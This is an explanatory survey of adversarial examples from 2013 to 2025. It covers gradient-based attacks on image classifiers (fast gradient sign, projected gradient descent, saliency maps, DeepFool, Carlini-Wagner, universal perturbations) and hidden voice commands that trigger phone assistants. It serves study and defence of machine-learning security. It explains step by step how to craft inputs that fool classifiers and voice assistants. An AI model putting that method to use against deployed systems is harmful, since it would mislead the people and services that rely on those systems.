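# Adversarial examples in image recognition and hidden voice commands, 2016-2018

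## What adversarial examples are, and how machines classify images and transcribe speech

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would not. The input may be a photograph, a sound recording, an email or a computer file. Security researchers studied the problem in spam filters from 2004, and in 2013 two groups independently showed that neural networks, the kind of model behind most modern image and speech recognition, are also vulnerable. Between 2016 and 2018, researchers extended the work from digital images to printed objects and phone voice assistants.

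The best-known image case comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier built at Google, labelled correctly, and added a faint pattern computed from the classifier. The pattern changed each value in the image by at most .007 on the classifier's number scale, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look identical to a person, but GoogLeNet with high confidence labelled the second one a gibbon, as Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) note in their review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*.

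One audio example uses the phrase "OK Google", which makes a phone start listening for a command. In *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016), Carlini, Mishra and colleagues distorted a recording of the phrase and played it through loudspeakers about three metres from two smartphones. The phones recognised it in 38 of 40 trials. Online workers asked to transcribe the distorted recording got its meaning 22% of the time, compared with 89% for the undistorted one. "OK Google" was the most successful of the three phrases the team tried.

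### The definition

Write f for the model, x for the original input and y for the correct output. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, a list of numbers as long as x, to add to x. The perturbation has to stay within a budget ε, written ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where the double bars stand for some measure of size. In an untargeted attack any mistake will do:

f(x + δ) ≠ y

In a targeted attack the model has to produce one wrong output t that the attacker chose beforehand:

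f(x + δ) = t

The sum x + δ must also be a valid input, so each pixel's value must stay within the range from black to white. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, still uses these terms in its current guide to attacks on machine learning.

An attacker who can make a classifier give any chosen wrong answer can also mount an untargeted attack, by choosing the wrong answer that requires the smallest change to the input. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, therefore treat the untargeted attack as weaker and leave it aside. The gap between targeted and untargeted attacks is wider for speech. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, point out that an attacker gains little when a recogniser writes "test sentense" for "test sentence".

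The budget is an imperfect substitute for the words "although a person would not", since no formula captures exactly what people notice. Hidden voice commands do not fit the formula at all, because they do not resemble the recording they started from. Carlini and Wagner observe in a footnote to their 2016 paper that, strictly speaking, such commands are for this reason not adversarial examples. They still belong to the same subject, because the attacker exploits the same difference between how a machine and a person interpret a signal. In 2018 Carlini and Wagner made audio adversarial examples in the strict sense. They altered recordings so slightly that each stayed over 99.9% similar to the original, and a speech recogniser transcribed them as whatever phrase the two had chosen.

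### Pixels, logits and probabilities

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey picture of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 brightness values. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers.

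Most of the image experiments of the period used one of three public collections:

- MNIST holds small grey images of handwritten digits, 0 to 9.
- CIFAR-10 holds small colour images of objects and animals in ten classes.
- ImageNet holds larger photographs, and the usual task is to sort them into 1,000 classes.

A neural network multiplies the list of pixel values by a table of weights, adds some constants, applies a simple rule such as turning every negative number into zero, and repeats this layer after layer. The last layer gives one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives "panda" a logit of 2, "gibbon" 1 and "bus" 0. The probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the classifier's answer is "panda".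 If an attacker raises the gibbon logit to 3, the probability of "gibbon" rises to 71% and that of "panda" falls to 26%.

The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model is on one input. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. In the example, it starts at 0.41 and rises to 1.35 after the attacker's push. The gradient of the loss shows whether the loss rises or falls, and how fast, when something else changes slightly. During training, the computer keeps the images fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the weights to adjust each weight slightly so that the loss falls. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, which gives one number per pixel. The sign of that number shows whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the loss. The attacker computes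 this gradient with backpropagation, the same procedure that training uses, so it takes little computation. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss as though t were the correct class and tries to lower it.

### Measuring the change

Nearly all the perturbation budgets in this literature use one of three norms. For example, an image of four pixels might have the perturbation δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0).

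- The ℓ0 norm counts the entries that changed, here 2.
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of 0.03² + 0.04², here 0.05.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, here 0.04.

The perturbation δ = (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) has an ℓ0 norm of 4, an ℓ2 norm of 0.04 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.02, so it is larger than the previous perturbation by the first measure and smaller by the other two. A limit on the ℓ0 norm lets the attacker change a few pixels completely, while a limit on the ℓ∞ norm lets the attacker change every pixel slightly.

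The visible effect of a given ε depends on the data. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of .25 on MNIST, a quarter of the full brightness range. They argued that this was acceptable because each MNIST pixel is essentially "ink" or "no ink" and people can still read the altered digits easily. A photograph altered that much would look clearly damaged.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain how a change of .007 per pixel can alter the label a classifier gives a picture of a panda. Their explanation uses a score that is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If each value moves by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, every shift pushes the score in the same direction. With n pixel values and weights of average size m, the score moves by ε × m × n. If ε is .007 and m is 0.01, the score moves by about 0.05 for a digit with 784 values and by about 10.5 for a photograph with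 150,528 values, even though each value changes by the same amount in both images. Random noise does not have this effect, because its pushes up and down mostly cancel.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" proposed that common deep networks, though not weighted sums, behave enough like them to be fooled in the same way, because designers favour nearly linear parts that are easy to train. In support, the paper reported that perturbations calculated on this assumption reliably fooled a wide range of models.

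### From sound to words

A microphone signal is also a list of numbers, typically 16,000 samples a second, each a 16-bit value. This is far too much detail for a recogniser to match directly against words. Carlini and colleagues describe the typical system of 2016 as having four steps. The system first discards frequencies outside the range of the human voice and stretches that are too quiet. It then cuts the sound into frames of around 20 milliseconds and reduces each frame to a few features. Next, a statistical model matches the features to speech sounds and words. Finally, the system ranks the candidate texts using grammar or which words tend to occur together.

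The features are nearly always mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs. In CMU Sphinx, the open-source recogniser that the team took apart, a frame is 410 samples long, about 26 milliseconds, and a new frame begins every 10 milliseconds, so neighbouring frames overlap. For each frame Sphinx does the following:

1. It weakens the low frequencies.
2. It fades out the beginning and end of the frame.
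3. It computes how much energy the frame has at each of 257 frequencies, using a Fourier transform.
4. It pools these into 40 bands and takes the logarithm of each. The bands follow the mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly the way listeners judge pitch.
5. It applies a cosine transform, which describes the overall shape of those 40 values, and keeps the first 13 numbers.

The 410 samples become 13 coefficients. Sphinx subtracts a running average, which evens out differences in loudness and pitch. It then appends each coefficient's rate of change and how fast that rate is changing, for 39 numbers in all.

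Next, the acoustic model estimates which speech sound, or phoneme, each frame belongs to. Sphinx splits every phoneme into a beginning, a middle and an end. For each part it stores a Gaussian mixture, a set of eight bell-shaped curves that describe where the 39 numbers usually fall. Many recognisers of the time already used a neural network instead. The decoder then looks for words. In Sphinx it is a hidden Markov model, in effect a map of which parts of phonemes may follow which. Each part can repeat, so the model fits both slow and fast speech, and every complete route through the map spells words from the dictionary. The decoder keeps the 100 most promising routes as it searches. Some newer systems, such as Mozilla's DeepSpeech, skip the phonemes and give probabilities for letters instead.

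The step from 410 numbers to 13 matters most to an attacker because it discards information, so many different sounds end up with nearly the same coefficients. Listeners rely on some of that discarded information to make out speech. The team used this to make the distorted "OK Google" by computing coefficients from a normal recording and rebuilding a sound from those coefficients alone, with some noise added.

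### Decibels and wake words

Audio papers measure perturbations in decibels, a logarithmic scale for comparing two signals. The value is 20 × log₁₀ of the ratio of their amplitudes. A sound at −20 dB relative to another has one tenth of its amplitude and one hundredth of its power, because power is proportional to the square of amplitude. At −40 dB, the amplitude is one hundredth. Carlini and Wagner compare the loudest sample of the perturbation δ with the loudest sample of the original recording, so their measure is an ℓ∞ norm on a logarithmic scale. Their first attack averaged −31 dB, which means the perturbation's peak was about 3% of the recording's. They liken that to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking.

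Researchers running experiments in real rooms also use decibels to report loudness relative to a fixed reference level. In phone tests by Carlini and colleagues, the commands reached the phones at 88 dB over background noise of 73 dB. The signal-to-noise ratio was therefore 15 dB, which means the commands had between five and six times the amplitude of the noise.

A voice assistant waits for a wake word before it acts on commands, so an attacker's sound normally has to get past the wake-word detector first. In Apple's "Hey Siri" detector, as described in 2017, a small neural network runs all the time on a low-power chip. It takes in about 0.2 seconds of sound at a time and gives probabilities for about 20 classes of sound, which cover the sounds in the phrase, silence and other speech. The software adds up the scores for the right sounds in the right order and compares the total with a threshold.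 If the total is high enough, the main processor wakes and repeats the check with a larger network. The phone also compares the voice with five phrases that its owner recorded during set-up, and Apple's server can cancel the activation if its full recogniser transcribes something else, such as "Hey Seriously". Apple built these checks to reduce accidental activations, and tested for false alarms as rare as one a week. After a near miss, the detector becomes more sensitive for a few seconds so that a user who repeats the phrase gets through. A later description from Apple adds a component that analyses the whole utterance to judge whether the speaker was addressing Siri.

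### What the attacker knows

Goodfellow and colleagues needed GoogLeNet's weights to calculate the gradient they used to make the panda's pattern. This is a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters. The researchers who distorted "OK Google" knew nothing about the inside of Google's recogniser. They played it sounds, looked at what it transcribed and adjusted the distortion, which makes theirs a black-box attack. Many cases fall between the two, for instance when the attacker knows the type of model but not its weights. A full threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

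White-box attacks assume that the attacker knows a great deal about the system. The main reason to study them, which NIST gives, is that they test a system against the worst case. Black-box attacks assume less, but the attacker usually knows something. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) note that anyone attacking an image classifier knows what task it performs and that its inputs are pixels, and can therefore guess what kind of pictures it was trained on. That is often enough to train a substitute model, mount a white-box attack on it, and hope that the result also works on the real target.

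### From spam filters to neural networks

Biggio and Roli argue that the first adversarial examples were spam emails, and they object to histories that begin with neural networks. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get an email past a linear filter, which adds up a weight for each word, and still leave it readable. Spammers were already misspelling suspicious words and padding their emails with innocent ones.

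For a while researchers hoped that non-linear models would be safer. Šrndić and Laskov reported in 2013 that their most aggressive evasion strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past such a model, but they had designed that strategy with linear models in mind. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, published in 2013 and released openly online in 2017), which Šrndić and Laskov co-wrote, overturned the result with an attack that followed the gradient of the classifier's score. The detectors counted keywords in a PDF file's structure, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove any, since removal might break the file. Five to ten additions were nearly always enough to get past a linear detector. The attack worked almost as well when the attacker had no access to the detector's weights and instead trained a substitute on 100 files.

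Neural networks were harder to evade at first because their score was almost flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and gave the attacker no direction. When Biggio and colleagues added a term to the attack that drew the malicious file towards known harmless ones, the networks became much easier to evade. The paper also includes an image example, in which a linear classifier misclassifies a handwritten "3" as a "7".

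Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found the same phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) while trying to understand what image networks learn, without any attacker in mind. They used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's classification. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected to see the background or the objects change visibly. The changes were instead almost imperceptible. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled every photograph in one altered set an ostrich, although the photographs showed a variety of subjects. The paper introduced the name "adversarial examples".

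The different starting points led to different definitions. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation δ that causes an error, a sensible way to measure a network's sensitivity. Biggio and colleagues limited the size of the perturbation and looked for the most confident error within that limit, because a defender can stop an input that barely crosses the decision boundary by moving the boundary slightly. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples must be minimal. Their argument is stronger for judging security, since a real attacker has no reason to stop at the smallest change that works.

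Szegedy and colleagues also tested whether any change of similar size would do the same harm. They added random noise to MNIST images until people could hardly read the digits, and a network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as strong as that noise reduced accuracy to zero.

They also found that adversarial examples transfer, meaning that one made for a given network often fools a different one. They split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a separate network on each, so the two networks had no training images in common. Examples made for the first network fooled the second only 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same strength. When they increased the average size of the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the rate rose to 43%, while the rate for random noise of that strength was 2.7%.

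## Computing a misleading image from the classifier's own gradients

The white-box attacks of 2013 to 2017 all compute gradients with respect to the pixels, but they use different methods to turn those gradients into a perturbation. The number of gradients computed for one image ranges from one to as many as 200,000.

### L-BFGS: a slow search for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues wanted the shortest δ, measured by the ℓ2 norm, for which f(x + δ) = t and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. An optimiser cannot work with the condition f(x + δ) = t directly, because a label jumps from one class to another and has no slope to follow. They replaced the condition with a penalty and minimised

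c · ‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t)

The constant c balances the first term, which keeps the change small, against the second, which moves the image towards the target class. If c is too large, the image barely changes and keeps its old label, while too small a value changes the image more than is needed to reach the target class. Szegedy and colleagues therefore solved the problem with different values of c to find the closest image that the network labelled t. The attack is named after their optimiser, L-BFGS, a general-purpose method that uses recent gradients to estimate how the loss curves.

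The search succeeded on every image tested, for every network. For AlexNet, the average distortion across 64 photographs was 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. On MNIST, the average distortion required to reduce accuracy to zero ranged from 0.058 to 0.14 across six models. The model that required 0.14 was a linear classifier so heavily constrained in training that it misclassified 20% of unaltered test digits.

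The method would find the true minimum only if the loss were convex (shaped like a single bowl), and a neural network's loss is not. It is also slow. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports that on a laptop it took more than 4 seconds for an MNIST digit and more than 50 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image on the larger of two networks.

### The fast gradient sign method and the linear argument

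Goodfellow and colleagues needed something cheap enough to run over and over during training. Their fast gradient sign method computes

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y))

where ∇ₓ stands for the gradient with respect to the pixels. One run of the image through the network and one of backpropagation are enough. The attacker discards the size of each number in the gradient and keeps only its sign, adding ε to the pixel where the sign is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative. The targeted version is x − ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, t)).

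It may seem wasteful to throw away the sizes, but this is exactly the right thing to do when the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, w · x. After the attack the score becomes

w · (x + δ) = w · x + w · δ

so the attacker wants to make w · δ as large as possible while changing no pixel by more than ε. Each pixel contributes wᵢδᵢ, which can be at most ε|wᵢ|, and it reaches that maximum when δᵢ = ε · sign(wᵢ). A pixel with a tiny weight should therefore move just as far as one with a large weight, since the budget charges nothing extra for it. The total shift is ε times the sum of all the |wᵢ|, which is the product ε × m × n from the panda example. Close to x, a network's loss is approximately loss(x) + ∇ₓ loss · δ, so the gradient takes the place of w.

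In a photograph with 150,528 pixel values, where every weight has size 0.001 and ε = 0.01, each value contributes 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001 to the score. When all the contributions have the same sign, they shift the score by about 1.5. If the signs are random instead, the contributions average out to zero, and the typical size of their sum grows with the square root of the number of terms, giving 0.00001 × √150,528, or about 0.004. The attack therefore shifts the score about 388 times as far as random noise of the same strength, a ratio equal to the square root of the number of values. For an MNIST digit, with 784 values, the ratio is only 28. In the earlier example with three classes, "gibbon" trailed "panda" by one point, so a shift of 1.5 in the gap between them is enough to change the label, but a shift of 0.004 is not.

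Goodfellow and colleagues first tried the method on a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s, where the calculation is exact. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = .25. With the same ε, a shallow softmax classifier for all ten digits misclassified 99.9% of the altered images. A deeper "maxout" network misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A similar network for CIFAR-10 misclassified 87.15% of altered images at ε = .1.

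"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports a direct test of whether a deep network behaves like a linear model. The test moved an image of one digit steadily along the direction of the attack and recorded the network's ten logits. The logits followed nearly straight lines with a few bends, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of perturbation sizes (ε). Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier idea that they sit in tiny isolated pockets. This supports the linear explanation for that network, although later researchers proposed rival explanations, which are discussed in the section on adversarial training.

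### Many small steps: the iterative attack and projected gradient descent

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, split the single large step into many small ones and recomputed the gradient after each:

x₀ = x,  xₖ₊₁ = Clip( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(xₖ, y)) )

If a pixel is more than ε from its original value or outside the range 0 to 255, the Clip function resets it to the nearest permitted value. The attack used α = 1, one brightness level, and ran for ε + 4 or 1.25ε steps, whichever was smaller. For ε = 16, that is 20 steps, which take about 20 times as much computation as the one-step attack.

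A second version aims for a specific wrong class. ImageNet has many similar classes, so an untargeted attack may only make a network mistake one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore steered each image towards the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, which for a dog might be an aeroplane.

"Adversarial examples in the physical world" compared the methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using Google's Inception v3 classifier. The one-step method halved accuracy at ε = 2, the smallest limit on pixel changes tested, but raising ε to 32 hardly lowered it further. Accuracy approached zero only at ε = 128, when people could no longer recognise the pictures either. The basic iterative method lowered accuracy more than the one-step method at every ε below 48. The least-likely-class version made the network misclassify most images even at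 a fairly small ε, and left the pictures easy to recognise.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, identified this procedure as projected gradient descent, a standard technique for optimising under constraints. "Projected" refers to moving each result back to the nearest point within the budget, which for the ℓ∞ norm is the same as clipping. They started from a random point within the budget instead of x, and repeated the attack from several such points.

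The attack uses random starts because the loss around an image has many separate peaks, and climbing the nearest one may miss a much higher one elsewhere. To find out how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues attacked a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images from 100,000 random starting points each. The attacks ended at clearly different points but at nearly the same loss, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find a much higher loss than projected gradient descent does, but acknowledged that higher, isolated peaks might still exist. Because the experiment covered only a few small images from two datasets, it is stronger evidence that restarts seldom help on such networks than that the attack finds the worst case everywhere.

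### Why one step understates a model's weakness

A gradient gives the slope of the loss at one point, but the one-step attack moves the full distance ε as if that slope were constant. Where the loss curves, the step can overshoot a peak or continue well past the point where its direction stops increasing the loss. An iterative attack takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

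Against an undefended network, one step is often enough to cause some error. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network that was 99.2% accurate, and the one-step attack with ε = 0.3 reduced its accuracy to 6.4%. The gap between the one-step and iterative methods is much larger when the attacker wants a particular label. Carlini and Wagner gave each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs a random target label and searched for the smallest ε that would work. The one-step method reached the target for only 2% of the photographs at any ε, while the iterative method reached it for 99%. One step also fails against speech recognisers, where an attacker usually wants a particular sentence.

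The difference matters most when someone is testing a defence. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on attacked images, a method that a later section covers, and then measured how many test images the networks still classified correctly:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 of 255 | MNIST, ε = 0.3 of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 98.8% |
| One step | 56.1% | 95.6% |
| Iterative, one start | 50.0% (7 steps), 45.8% (20 steps) | 93.2% (40 steps), 91.8% (100 steps) |
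| Iterative, 20 starts | not reported | 90.4% (40 steps), 89.3% (100 steps) |

Testing the CIFAR-10 network, which was trained against the iterative attack, with only a one-step attack would overestimate its robust accuracy by at least ten percentage points. Networks trained only against one-step attacks with a large ε did far worse, because they learned to handle the narrow set of images those attacks produce and had no resistance to the iterative attack.

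Mądry and colleagues also point to an earlier paper that used only the one-step attack and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. That figure cannot reflect real robustness. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, leaving a classifier no way to tell them apart.

A one-step attack can also fail because of rounding. Defensive distillation, an early defence, made the logits so large that the gradient of the softmax output rounded to zero. The attack then had no gradient signs to use, although adversarial examples still existed.

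### The saliency-map attack: changing a few pixels

The attacks described so far can change every pixel. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, instead looked for a few pixels to change a lot, which keeps the ℓ0 norm of the change small. Their attacker knows the network's structure and weights but needs none of its training data.

The attack begins with what they call the forward derivative, a table that shows how much each class score rises when each pixel gets brighter. For MNIST it has ten rows and 784 columns. From this table the attacker builds a saliency map, which ranks pixels by how useful they are for reaching the target. A useful pixel raises the score of the target class and lowers the scores of the other classes taken together. The attack works with pairs of pixels, p and q, and computes two sums:

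- α is the effect of the two pixels on the target's score.
- β is their effect on all the other scores added up.

Among the pairs with α > 0 and β < 0, the attacker picks the one with the largest −α × β and sets both pixels to an extreme of the brightness range. The attacker then recomputes the table and repeats until the label changes to t or the number of altered pixels reaches a limit.

On MNIST, the attack made the classifier assign digits to a chosen wrong class 97.10% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 out of 784. Computing each image took less than a second. The changes are visible as specks, but people still read the original digit.

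The search over pairs of pixels does not scale to large images. An image for Inception v3 has 268,203 values, and Carlini and Wagner estimated that each step would take about 2³⁶ (69 billion) operations. When they searched single pixels instead, the success rate fell sharply. They also found that the ranking is flawed because it gives every class equal weight, including classes that have no chance of being chosen. If changing a pixel raises the target's score by 10 but raises the least likely class's score by 15, the attack does not change that pixel, even though doing so would help.

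### DeepFool: stepping to the nearest boundary

In the gradient sign methods, the attacker chooses ε. DeepFool instead estimates the smallest perturbation that would make the network misclassify an image, and the size of that perturbation gives a measure of the network's robustness.

Consider a linear classifier with two classes that decides by the sign of f(x) = w · x + b. The boundary is the flat surface where f is zero, and the shortest way to it is straight along w:

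δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

For example, suppose a classifier with weights w = (3, 4), which have length 5, assigns a two-pixel image a score of 0.5. The formula gives δ = (−0.06, −0.08), which has length 0.1. Adding δ to the image changes the score by −0.18 − 0.32 = −0.5, which brings it to 0, the boundary.

With more classes, there is one boundary between the current class y and each other class k. If Z stands for the logits, the distance to that boundary is approximately

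|Zₖ(x) − Z_y(x)| / ‖∇Zₖ(x) − ∇Z_y(x)‖

DeepFool computes this for every k, picks the smallest and steps to that boundary. Since a network's real boundaries are curved, the step usually lands slightly off, so the method repeats the calculation from the new point until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then lengthened the total perturbation by 2% to make sure the image crossed the boundary. The attack is untargeted, because the nearest boundary determines the new label.

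"DeepFool: A Simple and Accurate Method to Fool Deep Neural Networks" reports the ℓ2 norm of each perturbation as a percentage of the image's ℓ2 norm. On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19%, compared with 4.7% for the one-step method. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool and L-BFGS produced perturbations of similar size, 2.3% and 2.4%, but DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and L-BFGS took more than 50.

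The comparison with the one-step method unfairly favours DeepFool. The one-step method keeps the ℓ∞ norm small, but a perturbation that moves every pixel by ε has a large ℓ2 norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used a single ε for each network, large enough to fool it on 90% of the images and so larger than most of them needed. The comparison with L-BFGS is fairer because L-BFGS also minimises ℓ2, and it shows that a few well-chosen steps can replace a long search.

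### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the original problem of finding the smallest change that produces a chosen label, and examined each choice in the L-BFGS method. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ)

where g is a new measure of how far the image is from the target class. Here c multiplies the second term, so a larger c puts more pressure on the label.

Earlier attacks used the same loss as training, which depends on the softmax probabilities. Carlini and Wagner compared seven alternatives and chose one based on logits:

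g(x′) = max( largest other logit − target's logit, −κ )

With κ = 0, g is the amount by which the target's logit falls short of the highest other logit. If "panda" has a logit of 2 and "gibbon" has 1, then g is 1 for an attacker who wants "gibbon", and it falls to zero when "gibbon" catches up. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a survey, points out that the optimiser then works only on shrinking the distance. The training loss never quite reaches zero, so an optimiser using it keeps raising the target's confidence, which makes the change to the image larger. An attacker who wants a confident error can set κ above zero, which requires the target's logit to lead by that margin.

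Using logits also makes c easier to choose. When a network is confident about an image, the target's probability is close to zero and hardly responds to small changes. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about one millionth at the original image and about one half near the adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search is therefore about a million times too large by the end, and the optimiser moves straight to the target without keeping the distance small. Logits change at a nearly constant rate, so one value of c works throughout. In a test on MNIST with random targets, the logit margin succeeded on every image, while the same margin computed from probabilities succeeded on 44%.

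The second change keeps pixels within range. If the optimiser clips a pixel at 0 or 1, it may lose the slope there and leave the pixel stuck. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each pixel as

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½ (tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

and searched over wᵢ, which here is a free variable and not a weight. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the right-hand side lies between 0 and 1 for any wᵢ, and the optimiser needs no limits.

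Finally, they looked for the smallest c that still produced the target label. They used 20 rounds of binary search with up to 10,000 optimisation steps in each, although most searches came close to their final result within the first 1,000 steps of a round. They then rounded each pixel to one of the 256 values that an image file can hold. Rounding can undo such small changes, and when it did, they adjusted single pixels until the attack worked again.

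The other two norms needed workarounds because neither gives an optimiser a useful gradient. For ℓ0, they ran the ℓ2 attack, froze the pixel that contributed least to the result, and repeated this until the attack failed with the remaining pixels. For ℓ∞, penalising only the largest change, as the norm does, made the optimiser alternate between two pixels, so they penalised every change above a threshold and lowered the threshold by 10% each time the attack succeeded.

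The table shows their comparison for random targets. It gives the average size of the perturbation on a scale from 0 to 1 (for ℓ0, the number of pixels), with the success rate in brackets.

| Attack | Norm | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | ℓ∞ | 0.26 (42%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.064 (2%) |
| Iterative | ℓ∞ | 0.19 (100%) | 0.014 (100%) | 0.01 (99%) |
| Carlini-Wagner | ℓ∞ | 0.16 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) | 0.006 (100%) |
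| Saliency map | ℓ0 | 56 (100%) | 58 (100%) | too slow to run |
| Carlini-Wagner | ℓ0 | 16 (100%) | 13 (100%) | 410 (100%) |
| Carlini-Wagner | ℓ2 | 1.76 (100%) | 0.33 (100%) | 0.96 (100%) |

DeepFool cannot aim for a chosen class, so Carlini and Wagner compared it with their own attack aimed at the easiest target class for each image. On ImageNet, DeepFool needed an ℓ2 change of 0.91, and their attack needed 0.32. Their attacks improved greatly on earlier ones for ℓ0 and ℓ2 but only slightly for ℓ∞, where the much simpler iterative method was already close. The new attacks typically took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier ones for ℓ2 and ℓ∞, though never more than a few minutes per image.

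A stronger attack can also lead to a different conclusion about what a network has learned. Papernot and colleagues started from an all-black image and altered pixels until a network classified it as a given digit. For 0, 2, 3 and 5, a person could recognise the digit in the result, which made it seem that the network required the digit's shape. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their own attacks and needed smaller changes, and none of the resulting images looked like digits.

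### Universal perturbations

These attacks compute a new perturbation for every image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single, barely visible pattern can make a network misclassify most natural images. An attacker can compute the pattern once and add it to images created later.

Two conditions define such a pattern v, in the form that the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses. Its norm must stay within a budget, ‖v‖ ≤ ε, and the label must change for at least a chosen share of images, for instance 80%:

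P( f(x + v) ≠ f(x) ) ≥ 0.8

The attacker builds v from a set of training images, starting with v = 0:

1. Take the next image and add the current v.
2. If the label has not changed, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that pushes the image over a boundary, and add that change to v.
3. If v now exceeds the budget, move it back to the nearest point within the budget.
4. Go through the whole set repeatedly until v fools the network on the chosen share of images.

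Step 3 can undo some of the progress made on earlier images, so success is not guaranteed. The method works because the useful directions for different images overlap. According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), 2,000 training images, or two for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, were enough to produce a pattern that fooled ImageNet models on about half of all images.

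The linear argument makes this less surprising, because in a purely linear classifier with two classes, the best perturbation is ε · sign(w) or its negative, whatever the picture shows. Goodfellow and colleagues had already noted in 2014 that the direction of a perturbation matters more than its starting point, and that perturbations should therefore carry over between images. In Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' interpretation, one perturbation crosses the boundaries around many images because those boundaries lie at similar angles. Their perturbations also worked well on networks other than the one they had used to compute them.

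### What AttackBench found in 2025

By the 2020s researchers had many gradient attacks to choose from, and most new ones were claimed to outperform earlier ones. Cinà, Rony and colleagues, in *AttackBench* (2025), compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, all untargeted, under equal conditions. They used nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, most of them with defences, and allowed each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

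For every image, they recorded the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found. They then scored each attack by how close it came to that minimum across all budgets, from 0% for an attack that found nothing useful to 100% for one that always matched the best. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ norm, a targeted variant of APGD scored highest, at 97.6%. APGD is a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, and the targeted variant tries several target classes and keeps the best result. The best version of Kurakin's iterative method from 2016 scored 94.6%, ordinary projected gradient descent 93.2%, the one-step method 62.9% and one version of DeepFool 46.8%. For ℓ∞, going from one step to many therefore improved the score much more than all the refinements since.

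A Carlini-Wagner implementation scored only 62.5% in the same test, mostly because computation was limited. The search for c and the optimisation had to share 2,000 passes, whereas the original search could use a hundred times as many steps. DeepFool stopped after about 130 forward passes, well under the limit.

The same attack could score very differently depending on whose code ran it. For the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute sizes of all the changes, APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in its original code and 26% in ART, a widely used library. ART restarted the attack from five random points by default instead of one, so the attack used up its allowance early. On ImageNet, two versions of APGD scored 95.9% and 36.2% for ℓ2. Their default loss functions differed, and the better one used differences between logits, much as Carlini and Wagner had recommended. The team also found programming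 errors that made some attacks crash, including a version of DeepFool that failed on certain labels.

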